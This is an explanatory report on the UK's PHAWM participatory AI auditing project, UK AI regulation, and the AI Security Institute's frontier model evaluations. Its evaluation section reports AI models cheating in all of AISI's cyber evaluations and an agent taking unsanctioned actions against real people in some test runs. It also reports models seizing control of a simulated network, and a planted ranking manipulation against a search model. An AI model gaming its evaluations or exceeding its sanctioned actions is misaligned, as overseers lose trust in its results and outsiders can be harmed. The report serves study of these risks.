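# The PHAWM participatory auditing project in Responsible AI UK and UK AI governance

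## UK AI regulation and algorithm auditing before PHAWM, 2022 to early 2024

Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) is a £3.5 million UK research project, led by the University of Glasgow, to build tools that let people with no training in AI audit AI applications. Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme, announced it in May 2024. The UK has no dedicated AI regulator and relies on existing regulators for areas such as data protection, finance and medicines, so it is unclear who would act on the findings of such an audit.

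### What an AI audit is

An AI audit is a systematic, documented check of an AI system against stated criteria, which might come from a statute, a technical standard or a company's own policy. How an auditor can check a system depends largely on what it does. Predictive AI uses patterns in past data to estimate something about a case, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and an auditor can often compare the estimate with what later happened. Generative AI produces new material, such as text or images, in response to a request. An auditor checking a generated summary usually has no single correct version to compare it with.

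The UK government uses "AI assurance" to mean all the ways of showing that an AI system can be trusted, including audit, but usage had not settled in these years. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) used "audit" as the umbrella term, covering anything from a review of a firm's paperwork to an inspection of its code. The forum (DRCF) brings together four regulators: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Ofcom, which oversees communications. It makes no decisions of its own and issued the paper for discussion, not as policy.

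Audits also differ by who does them. In an internal audit, a team inside the organisation that builds or uses the system examines it. The team can in principle see everything, but outsiders can do little to check its conclusions. External auditors are either paid consultants or uninvited academics, journalists or campaigners. Regulator-led audits rely on legal powers. The CMA can demand data and code, the ICO can carry out on-site tests and interviews, and the FCA can make a firm pay an approved expert to assess it.

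### The DRCF's 2022 paper on auditing algorithms

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum based its case for algorithm auditing on unequal information. A system's developers usually know more about it than the organisation that buys it, which in turn knows more than its customers or its regulator. An audit narrows the gap because a party with "suitable specialist knowledge" examines the system and tells the others about its effects.

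The forum then sorted audits by how far into the system the auditor looks:

- A governance audit checks whether the organisation has suitable policies and has followed them, including whether the human overseer really scrutinises what the system recommends.
- An empirical audit measures the system's effects from its inputs and outputs. The Advertising Standards Authority, for instance, created digital avatars to find out whether children were seeing gambling adverts online.
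- A technical audit goes into the data, the source code or the method, including the objective that the developers optimised.

A platform that filters hate speech could undergo all three kinds of audit. A governance auditor would compare the platform's definition of hate speech with the legal one. An empirical auditor would use simulated users to post harmful, harmless and ambiguous messages and see how the filter treated them. A technical auditor would examine the filter's training data. Empirical audits need the least access, but they generally show that something is wrong without showing why, and the forum saw them as a possible first step before a technical audit.

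Some developers retrain their models weekly or daily, so the results of even a good audit may soon no longer hold. Auditors also cannot try every possible input.

To learn how auditing worked in practice, the forum interviewed 14 experts and held two workshops, one for academics and civil society groups and one for industry. The sample was small and not random, so it shows what worried practitioners better than how common each problem was. Participants described a young market in which, outside heavily regulated fields such as health and aviation, anyone could sell algorithm audits and it was unclear which standard an auditor should apply. The forum concluded that an audit without agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

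Narrow scope was another weakness of audits. The recruitment company HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA to review its technology for judging job interviews, then claimed that the audit had found no bias. According to press reports, the two companies had agreed to examine only one use case, which left out the assessments that used facial analysis. The audit of Pymetrics, which sells candidate screening, was a better example. Researchers at Northeastern University audited its algorithms jointly with the company and secured the right to publish. They found that the algorithms were not entirely free of bias but did implement the fairness guarantees the company had advertised.

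People who agree on an audit's scope may still disagree about what counts as fair. The news organisation ProPublica compared the predictions of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, with what happened over two years, and reported racial bias. The company behind the tool, using a different definition of fairness, replied that there was no harmful bias. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum noted that many statistical definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive. Someone therefore has to choose a definition before measuring starts, and technical skill does not settle that choice. This is probably the best starting point in the forum's paper for arguing that affected people should take part in audits, though the forum did not draw that conclusion and instead suggested sector-specific guidance or standards.

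An auditor paid by the company it audits has little incentive to find fault, and some experts feared that large technology companies and the "Big Four" accounting firms would come to dominate auditing. Auditors working without a company's consent can struggle to get access. New York University researchers studying political disinformation on Facebook faced legal threats in 2020, and in 2021 the company disabled their accounts for scraping data.

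Several of the people consulted doubted that regulators could audit systems themselves at the necessary scale. The forum therefore considered supporting roles: saying when an audit should happen, setting standards, helping auditors get access, making sure that someone acts on the findings, and tackling misleading claims. It published six hypotheses for comment and listed drawbacks to each. All six were tentative, and four began with the words "there may be a role for some regulators". Regulators might accredit auditors, for example, which would reduce the need for regulatory audits, but accreditation without rules on publishing results could undermine accountability. They might also help to turn legal requirements into testable criteria, though some requirements may not be testable. More than a year later, *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023) still described the forum's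 work on the third-party audit market as a plan.

In the 2022 paper, people affected by algorithms have a role mostly after they have been harmed. An audit might give a rejected job applicant evidence that a CV filter was biased, but the forum saw no clear mechanism for using that evidence. Data protection law lets individuals contest some automated decisions, but some critics object that it offers no remedy to groups, which makes system-wide effects harder to detect. The forum suggested three ways for the public to report problems for others to judge: a database of incidents, a secure channel for sending information to regulators, and a petition or "super complaint" that could trigger a review.

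Civil society groups were already doing more than reporting. Foxglove, a digital rights non-profit, brought legal challenges over a Home Office visa algorithm and the algorithm that graded A-levels. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, paid a panel of Facebook users to share what appeared on their accounts. The forum also saw possible benefit in involving the public in designing systems. It did not propose the step PHAWM takes, which is to have people without expertise set an audit's criteria or judge its results.

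### The white paper of March 2023

While the DRCF considered auditing, ministers were settling how to regulate AI in general. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a white paper, a formal statement of policy, and it asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and securely throughout its life, while those responsible keep assessing its risks.
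- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how it reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for the system at each stage.
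- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest a harmful AI decision.

The department proposed neither a new statute nor a new regulator. It argued that risk depends on how AI is used, so the existing regulator in each field is best placed to judge it. For example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothes shop may share the same technology as one that forms part of a medical diagnosis. The department thought a single AI regulator would cause confusion and probably conflict with existing regulators. It also wanted evidence before legislating, because it feared that rigid legal requirements would hold back innovation and quickly become outdated, and it cited Sir Patrick Vallance's review of digital regulation, which had warned against rushing.

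The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected to create one legal duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", which would require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Ministers would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the system worked without it. The duty would have been light, because it would have bound regulators rather than companies, and a regulator could have considered a principle and decided that its sector needed no action.

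### Gaps between regulators, and principles without legal force

The department acknowledged that some AI risks fall between regulators' remits and that some regulators had little AI expertise. It also said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. Some regulators had told the department that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles. The framework would create no new rights or routes to redress, although redress was one of the five principles.

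The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, made 18 recommendations to the government and its foundation model taskforce in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). It found "significant gaps" in the regulation of AI in recruitment, policing and parts of the private sector, as UKTN reported in *UK AI regulation has ‘significant gaps’* (2023), and proposed an AI ombudsman to respond to people affected by AI. It also argued that the government's planned changes to data protection law would weaken existing means of redress, according to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

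The department's white paper included a worked example on recruitment, which is a good test of the objection. In it, a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, shortlists candidates automatically. The department's remedy was joint guidance on bias, information and redress, which the ICO, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the employment agency inspectorate could issue. Equality and data protection law would apply to such a firm regardless. But the framework did not oblige the three bodies to write the guidance, and a candidate who suspected bias would have had no new way to prove it.

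The public consultation drew 409 written responses. Over half of those who addressed the principles thought the principles would cover the main risks if regulators implemented them well. But most respondents called the existing routes to redress inadequate because AI harms are hard to identify and going to court is expensive. Most also favoured the statutory duty, and about a third wanted further legal measures.

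The government published its reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024), on 6 February 2024. Ministers now accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and they set out a case for binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the new AI Safety Institute had begun to study. The government's position on everyone else hardly changed. The department held that a non-statutory approach still offered "critical adaptability" and promised to keep the duty under review. On redress, it pointed to regulators' existing remits and continuing work on liability.

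The response said that a central team would look for risks no regulator covered, the department would review gaps in regulators' powers, and £10 million would go towards regulators' AI skills and tools. The money was meant particularly for regulators with less expertise. Split equally among the 13 that later published AI plans, it would have given each about £770,000. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, promised to improve links between regulators and the research it funded, and the department named Responsible AI UK as an example. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement law, saw "very little movement" in the response and a regulatory structure still under construction, a judgement that is hard to dispute on the legal force of the principles.

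The department had also asked regulators to publish their plans by 30 April 2024. It suggested that they cover their steps so far, the AI risks in their sectors, their current capability and their plans for the next 12 months, but it did not list auditing. The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) collects the 13 statements, from bodies including the Bank of England, the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the ICO planned to consult on technologies that infer people's emotions or characteristics from their bodies. Another law firm, Travers Smith, advised financial companies in *The FCA and Bank of England's "strategic approach" to AI* to expect to explain to their regulators how they had identified and managed AI risks. A legal briefing on Mondaq (2024) found that regulators varied widely in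 how far they had engaged with AI. A person's chances of finding a regulator ready to look at an audit therefore depended a good deal on the sector where the harm occurred.

### Assurance without a duty to audit

The government aimed to help a market for AI assurance grow. In the 2023 white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed audit as an assurance technique alongside impact assessment, performance testing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software. The department expected that organisations could not meet demand for assurance in-house, and it saw a chance for Britain to lead a new industry. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a unit within government, had published a roadmap for assurance in 2021. An AI Standards Hub followed in October 2022 and a portfolio of real-world examples in June 2023, and an introductory guide was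 due in spring 2024.

All of this was guidance, and the closest the government came to a requirement was in public procurement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a minimum standard of good practice for companies that sell AI, and said it would consult on making it mandatory for suppliers to the public sector.

Data protection law required an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data, and regulators could order an inspection when they investigated a firm, but no general rule obliged an organisation to audit an AI system, before launch or afterwards. Consultants, in-house engineers, academics, investigative journalists and regulators' technical staff carried out the audits that took place. A job applicant rejected by an automated filter could complain if she found out about the filter, but she had no say in what the auditors looked for.

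## PHAWM and the other Responsible AI UK keystone projects, 2024 to 2026

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) began in June 2023 as a four-year, £31 million research programme. The University of Southampton leads it, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) funds it. PHAWM's grant was part of a £12 million round in May 2024, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. Three "keystone" projects, including PHAWM, received £10.5 million of that, about £3.5 million each. Two smaller projects, on public views of AI and on the economics of responsible AI, shared £1.4 million.

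The other two keystones are PROBabLE Futures and AdSoLve. Northumbria University leads PROBabLE Futures, which studies AI in policing and the courts. Queen Mary University of London leads AdSoLve, which studies the limits of large language models. PHAWM is the largest consortium for which figures are available. It started with 25 researchers at seven universities and 23 partner organisations, according to the University of Glasgow's *UofG lends support to UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI* (2024). By February 2026, it had more than 30 researchers and 28 partners.

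| | PHAWM | PROBabLE Futures | AdSoLve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Predictive and generative AI in health, media, cultural heritage and Wikipedia | Probabilistic AI in policing, courts, prisons and probation | Large language models, especially in medicine and law |
| Method | Workshops where people without AI expertise help to design and try out audits | Public documents and interviews, with legal and technical analysis | Experiments on models and reviews of evaluation methods |
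| Partners | Seven universities; others include Public Health Scotland and Wikimedia | Northumbria and five other universities; law enforcement, technology firms and charities | Queen Mary University of London (lead) |
| Main output so far | A free auditing workbench | A catalogue of 58 AI tools | Research papers |
| Intended users | People who use AI or live with its decisions, and organisations that build or buy it | Police, lawyers, judges, developers and the public | Those who build or use language models in medicine and law |

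### PROBabLE Futures and AdSoLve

Probabilistic AI gives likelihoods, such as the chance that two photographs show the same face, where a user might expect a definite answer. Marion Oswald, who leads PROBabLE Futures, worries about one part of the justice system acting on another part's uncertain output. In her view, "a miscarriage of justice is only a matter of time". If one tool mistranscribes a recorded interview and a second summarises the faulty transcript, an officer reading the summary may have no sign of the error.

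Nobody had a full list of these tools, partly because police forces often buy and test them separately. For *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) searched public sources, interviewed 16 people and found 58 tools. They assigned each to one or more of eight stages of the justice process. They counted 44 in community policing and offender management, 43 in investigation and 37 in intelligence, but only two in charging decisions, one in trials and none in sentencing. Prison and probation had six each, mainly tools that predict risk.

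Taka and colleagues suggest that the thin coverage near the courts may reflect greater caution about decisions on guilt and punishment. It may also reflect whom they could interview, since nine of the 16 interviewees were police officers and two were legal practitioners. The officers came from seven of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, and some of the people approached refused, did not reply or withdrew. The true number of tools is probably higher than 58.

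Private companies supplied 57% of the tools, and 22% were developed in-house. A third were in regular use, while 38% had only reached the trial stage. About a quarter generated text or other content, for tasks such as drafting witness statements, and Taka and colleagues found that few of these had undergone much evaluation. Evaluation is difficult partly because there is no agreed standard for a good summary of a witness statement.

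Maria Liakata, who leads AdSoLve, pointed out in 2024 that UK judges could already use language models to summarise cases and that medical question-answering services were reaching the public. *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs in the context of Evidence-based Claim Verification* (2025), an AdSoLve paper, tested how well three commercial models judged real-world claims against evidence. The models could handle deduction, where the evidence settles the matter, but consistently failed at abduction, where they had to infer the most plausible explanation from incomplete evidence. Much stronger models have come out since, but the distinction is still useful for testing because a model that does well at deduction may do badly at abduction, and court and medical files require plenty of both.

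### What connects the three projects

PHAWM's clearest links to the other keystone projects are through people and funding. Muffy Calder and Michele Sevegnani, both computer scientists at Glasgow, work on PROBabLE Futures. Calder also chairs RAi UK's work on skills and gave the welcome at PHAWM's launch event in October 2024. Gina Neff, who contributes to RAi UK's policy work, leads PHAWM's independent advisory committee.

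RAi UK also runs shared events and speaks for the programme on policy. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists white papers, responses to government consultations and an annual meeting for all projects. Oswald and a colleague from PROBabLE Futures helped write the programme's response on copyright. But when a parliamentary committee asked for evidence on AI and human rights, PROBabLE Futures and RAi UK sent separate submissions.

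The keystone projects do not seem to have released any joint tool, dataset or study so far. This looks like a missed opportunity, because PROBabLE Futures has a catalogue of AI tools that affect suspects and prisoners, while PHAWM has a method for letting affected people examine such tools but no policing case to try it on.

### How a PHAWM audit works

PHAWM runs until March 2028 and has four use cases. Two concern predictive AI, one in health and the other in media content, which covers search engines and the detection of hate speech. The other two concern generative AI. In cultural heritage, the project studies AI that describes and summarises historical collections, with partners such as the National Library of Scotland. In collaborative content generation, it studies Wikipedia articles that people write with AI, particularly in languages with few editors.

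The project released its workbench, a free and open-source online tool, in February 2026. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) sets out four stages:

1. The audit instigator, meaning the organisation or person who sets up the audit, describes the AI application in plain language.
2. The instigator invites people to take part. They include users of the application and decision subjects, the people about whom it makes or informs decisions.
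3. Participants identify good and bad impacts, create metrics to measure them and assess whether the application meets their criteria. It passes or fails on the criteria that each participant has set.
4. The instigator gathers the results, picks out areas of concern and draws up an action plan.

An organisation can audit a system it has built or check a commercial product before buying it. These jobs differ because a buyer may see little of how the product works. O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson's *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* therefore presents the method as a clickable diagram with branches. The first choice is between predictive and generative AI. For instance, an auditor would look for bias and unfairness in a risk score, and for misinformation or offensive output in a text generator. The second choice depends on the auditor's access to the system,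 which can be transparent, translucent or opaque. An auditor of an opaque system can see little beyond its inputs and outputs. Many of the commercial tools that Taka and colleagues found in policing would probably be opaque.

O'Hara and colleagues use the term "event" where others use "harm", because they consider harm subjective and because events can be good as well as bad. Participants in the project's workshops also cared about the good ones.

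### The hospital admissions workshops

Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA) is a tool that NHS Scotland uses to predict a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. It produces monthly scores for about 80% of people in Scotland, according to RAi UK's *PHAWM*, and AI experts had already found bias in it. The detailed data are not public, which makes the tool hard for outsiders to audit.

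*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three two-hour workshops on SPARRA held in late 2024. The researchers chose 12 participants, aged 20 to 74, from 96 volunteers, giving priority to people from under-represented and marginalised groups. Ten returned for the second workshop and nine for the third.

In the first workshop, participants listed who SPARRA would affect and whether it would help or harm them. The facilitators condensed the negative effects into seven harms, which participants rated for likelihood and impact at the second workshop. Most of the ratings were close together, but participants rated one harm clearly higher than the rest: inaccurate scores for patients with "low resource access" could lead to untimely diagnoses. The third workshop dealt with the design of the auditing software.

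Turning that harm into a metric was much harder. Participants favoured simple measures such as parity, which would compare the average SPARRA scores of patients with low resource access and everyone else. They assumed that patients with few resources leave less data in the system and so receive less accurate scores. They wanted to distinguish the groups by income or employment status, but SPARRA does not use this information and the underlying data do not include it. Someone would have to collect it before the metric could be calculated.

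Even with the data, parity would be a poor test of this harm. In an invented example, the scores predict 100 emergency admissions in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. The average predicted risk is 10% in both groups, so the tool passes the parity test. Over the next year, 150 people in the first group and 100 in the second need emergency admission. The scores understated the first group's risk by a third, and doctors who relied on them would have given too little attention to the patients the participants were worried about. A perfectly accurate tool would have failed the parity test, because it would have predicted average risks of 15% and 10%.

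Comparing predictions with outcomes within each group would fix this. The first group has 100 predicted admissions for 150 actual ones, a ratio of 0.67, while the second group's ratio is 1. A statistician would probably suggest this comparison within minutes, but the participants picked a sensible harm and then a measure that could miss it. A participatory audit therefore needs expert help with choosing measures, from a facilitator or from the software.

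### Wider findings and the missing third verdict

The project reached a similar conclusion with a larger group. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents. The workshops covered SPARRA and a second application, the School Attachment Monitor, a prototype that analyses recordings of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. Some participants may also have attended the 2024 workshops, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

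Participants named some impacts missing from existing lists of AI harms, the strongest support so far for the project's central claim. They wanted audits to record benefits as well as harms. They struggled to decide how to measure impacts, but step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics helped, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026).

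The people who helped to design the workbench disliked having to choose between pass and fail, and asked for a third verdict for impacts that fit neither. For example, if a high SPARRA score prompts a call from the surgery that some patients welcome and others find alarming, it is hard to say whether the tool has passed. The university described only a pass or fail grade when it announced the workbench in February 2026, about six weeks before it publicised this finding. The announced version therefore seems to lack a third verdict, but the team is still refining the workbench and may add one.

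### What participants missed in search results

Those workshops were mainly about designing audits. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, came closer to carrying one out. In November and December 2025 they recruited 21 people on their university campus to audit a search tool the researchers had built on a copy of English Wikipedia. One version of the tool only matched keywords, while the other used a neural network, MonoT5, to reorder the results by meaning.

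For the query "famous doctor", the keyword version did badly, while MonoT5 got a perfect score on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first. Participants also preferred MonoT5, but they noticed that the doctors it returned were mostly European men. One wrote "All dead? All men?" on a sticky note. Participants then connected search rankings with wider effects such as political polarisation and the concentration of power in a few companies.

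A relevance score cannot detect that kind of skew, but an expert using an existing fairness metric might well have caught it. Rezk and colleagues did not run an expert audit for comparison, which weakens their evidence that users find things experts miss. Their results better support the claim that users notice problems nobody asked them to look for.

For the last task, the researchers planted a manipulated search result. They took the Wikipedia biography of Helen Keaney, which ranked 17th for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller, and inserted the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" into its title and snippet. This exploited a weakness in MonoT5 and moved the page into the top five. Although participants knew they were taking part in an audit, they accepted the results as genuine until facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely.

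Rezk and colleagues attribute this to trust, since MonoT5 had done well earlier and people stopped checking it. That is plausible, but every group did the tasks in the same order, with the rigged ranking last, so tiredness or the difficulty of spotting the edit could also explain it. An organisation that relied on lay auditors alone could miss deliberate tampering, and the researchers recommend participatory audits as a complement to expert ones.

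### Participation-washing and what remains untested

Critics of participatory projects warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people for appearances without giving them real influence. O'Hara and colleagues reply that PHAWM builds user agency into the process. Participants identify the events that matter to them, and the project developed its method through workshops with the kinds of people who would use it. They add that people can use the method inside or outside a formal audit regime.

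The reply answers part of the charge. An organisation that lets participants write the criteria gives up some control over the audit, and HireVue's narrow audit of its hiring software shows how much depends on who sets the scope. But the instigator still describes the system, chooses whom to invite and decides what to do about the findings. A company could invite its most satisfied customers. The four stages, as the university announced them, do not oblige it to publish a failing grade or change the product.

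A convenient metric can also make an unfair system look fair. The Digital Humanities Institute's *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies* lists this problem, "fairwashing", among the project's research challenges. The invented SPARRA example shows how it could happen without any bad intent.

A complete audit of a working system, with a record of what the instigator did afterwards, would provide better evidence, but the project's published studies do not yet seem to include one. It is also unclear whether two groups auditing the same application would reach similar verdicts, or how much participants would find without researchers present. O'Hara and colleagues left testing across different domains to future work. The search workshops have since added evidence from one more field, but they used a system that the researchers had built and fully understood.

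The project has started to take the workbench to a wider audience. One HealthTech's *Building Trustworthy AI* advertised a two-hour public session in Edinburgh in June 2026. PHAWM also plans training and a certification framework, and in February 2026 the university said support for certification was still in development. A certificate would give organisations a reason to pay for an audit, but its value would depend on who backed it. Because the 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, PHAWM has no single authority to ask for recognition and might have to persuade each regulator separately.

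## Participatory audits and the AI Security Institute's model evaluations, 2023 to 2026

PHAWM might have to persuade regulators one at a time, but the UK has one government body that tests AI full time, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its staff evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Ministers have said since 2025 that AISI will not focus on bias, which is one of PHAWM's main concerns.

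### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

The government launched the AI Security Institute at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute. Its stated goal then was to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026.

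Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He wrote to a select committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" (*Letter AI Security Institute*, UK Parliament, 2025). In a written statement, he added that its work does not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said his department dealt with those issues elsewhere, for example through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

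Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". His claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 goal, but it fits the institute's earlier testing. The first test results, published in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents and safeguards, but not bias. The renaming therefore probably changed the institute's promises more than its testing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the broken promise. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped.

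### Access by agreement

AISI can test models before release because their developers let it, though no law requires them to. The government has relied on non-legislative measures instead, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations" and has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

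Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that ministers had spent recent weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" suggests that someone had thought the access might end. Narayan also confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### How a frontier evaluation works

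An evaluation starts with a risk, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack by itself. The evaluators work out which abilities a model would need for the risk to become real, then build tasks that require them. For cyber risks, AISI at first adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and seldom included the monitoring a real defender would use. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, or simulated computer networks. In other fields, a task can be as simple as a set of questions with known answers.

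The evaluators then run the model many times. They measure what it can do with its safeguards off, and test the safeguards by trying to make it help with something it should refuse. The public risk depends on both results, since a very capable model is much less dangerous if almost nobody can get past its safeguards.

Counting successes is not enough to score a model. AISI found that raising the limit on computing per attempt changes the measured capability, so a low limit can make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A success rate alone would not reveal this, so staff also study transcripts of what the models did. The tests can cause harm too. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge that month,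 an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations online.

AISI's findings help developers fix weaknesses before a model is widely used, and they inform government. The institute publishes many of them. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### The Zero Energy test of December 2026

The latest large example is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range so far, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed its design. AISI had put a weak path into earlier ranges for models to find, but not into this one. The models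 had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems with no guidance from AISI on how to do so.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in 20. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

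The test conditions limit what follows from this. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other caveats:

- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack.
- It was small, with no cloud services and no real users, which is unusual for a company today.
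- Its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Most of these probably made the task easier than a real attack, but AISI said that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. The test is good evidence that these models can break into a carefully secured network when nobody is defending it, though it did not measure how often they would succeed against a company with a security team on duty.

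According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model was public. OpenAI launched the model within days and gave it the company's own "Critical" rating for cyber capability, which AISI later said its results supported. Those results became public about two weeks after the launch. The NCSC then responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

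### How the two practices differ

| | Participatory audit (PHAWM) | Frontier AI evaluation (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI application in a particular setting, such as SPARRA | A general-purpose model |
| Who sets the criteria | Users and decision subjects, with help from facilitators or software | AISI's specialists, sometimes with other experts such as the NCSC |
| Kind of harm | Unfair or inaccurate treatment of particular people; audits also record benefits | Mainly serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, and loss of control |
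| Evidence | Participants' judgements, and metrics where the data exist | Success rates, time and cost over repeated runs, plus transcripts |
| Access | Whatever the audit instigator can provide, sometimes only inputs and outputs | Models before release, some with safeguards off, if the developer agrees |
| Timing | Before an organisation buys a product, or while it uses one | Before and after release |
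| Who can act on the result | The audit instigator | The developer, the government, and organisations that need to protect themselves |

The difference in who sets the criteria is justified. In Zero Energy, a model either gained control of the research systems or did not, so a panel of patients or parents would have added nothing to the marking. But to judge whether SPARRA treats patients with few resources fairly, someone must first choose a definition of fairness, as in the COMPAS dispute.

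Experts have no such advantage in choosing which risks to test. When Kyle took bias off the list, he made a judgement about which harms matter most, and in his letter he defended it partly by saying that it met "public expectations" of the institute. A panel of the public would be a reasonable way to check that claim. So lay people can contribute even to frontier evaluation, by helping to set priorities rather than by scoring runs.

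The object of an evaluation matters because a model's effects depend on where people use it. According to Rough, some researchers think safety depends on the context and environment as well as the model's capabilities. The 2023 white paper made a similar argument for leaving AI to existing regulators. AISI's tests produce general findings about a model that thousands of companies may build on, whereas a PHAWM audit's findings are local and may not hold at another hospital.

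Neither practice is backed by legal powers. A developer could decline to give AISI its next model, and an organisation can decline to set up a PHAWM audit or ignore the result. But AISI is part of a government that can put pressure on developers, and its findings reached the NCSC, which advises every organisation in the country. A PHAWM audit's findings go to the instigator, who may have the most to lose from them.

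### What each would miss at a GP surgery

In an invented case, a GP surgery adopts an assistant that runs on a frontier model. The assistant reads patients' messages, summarises their records and suggests whom the doctor should see first. It tends to give lower priority to patients who write in poor English.

AISI may have tested the underlying model thoroughly and still not know that this happens. The problem comes from the surgery's instructions, its records and the way its patients write, none of which exist when AISI runs its tests. In a PHAWM audit, a patient who has struggled to make herself understood might think of it at once. The group could then send the assistant pairs of messages that describe the same symptoms in fluent and in broken English, and compare where it places them on the list.

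The same patients would be unlikely to find out whether the model could break into the surgery's network if its safeguards failed, because nothing on their screens would show it. The participants Rezk and colleagues recruited to audit a search tool missed even a planted result in plain view until facilitators prompted them. AISI's staff can test for dangers such as network break-ins if they have the right version of the model and enough computing power.

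Even together, the two checks would not show whether the assistant's order matches medical need. Clinicians would have to compare its suggestions with what turned out to be wrong with the patients. AISI would not be involved with SPARRA, because a tool that only predicts hospital admissions is not a general-purpose model.

### Documented links between PHAWM and AISI

The clearest documented link dates from May 2024. When RAi UK announced PHAWM and the other keystone projects, it said it was developing its own research programme "to support ongoing work across major initiatives", and named the AI Safety Institute as one of them. UKRI used the same wording. The statement described RAi UK's intentions for its own programme and gave PHAWM no task. At the time, nine months before the institute was renamed, its stated goal still included bias.

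AISI's list of its posts from February 2024 to October 2026 shows no work with PHAWM or RAi UK. The partners listed there include the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs.

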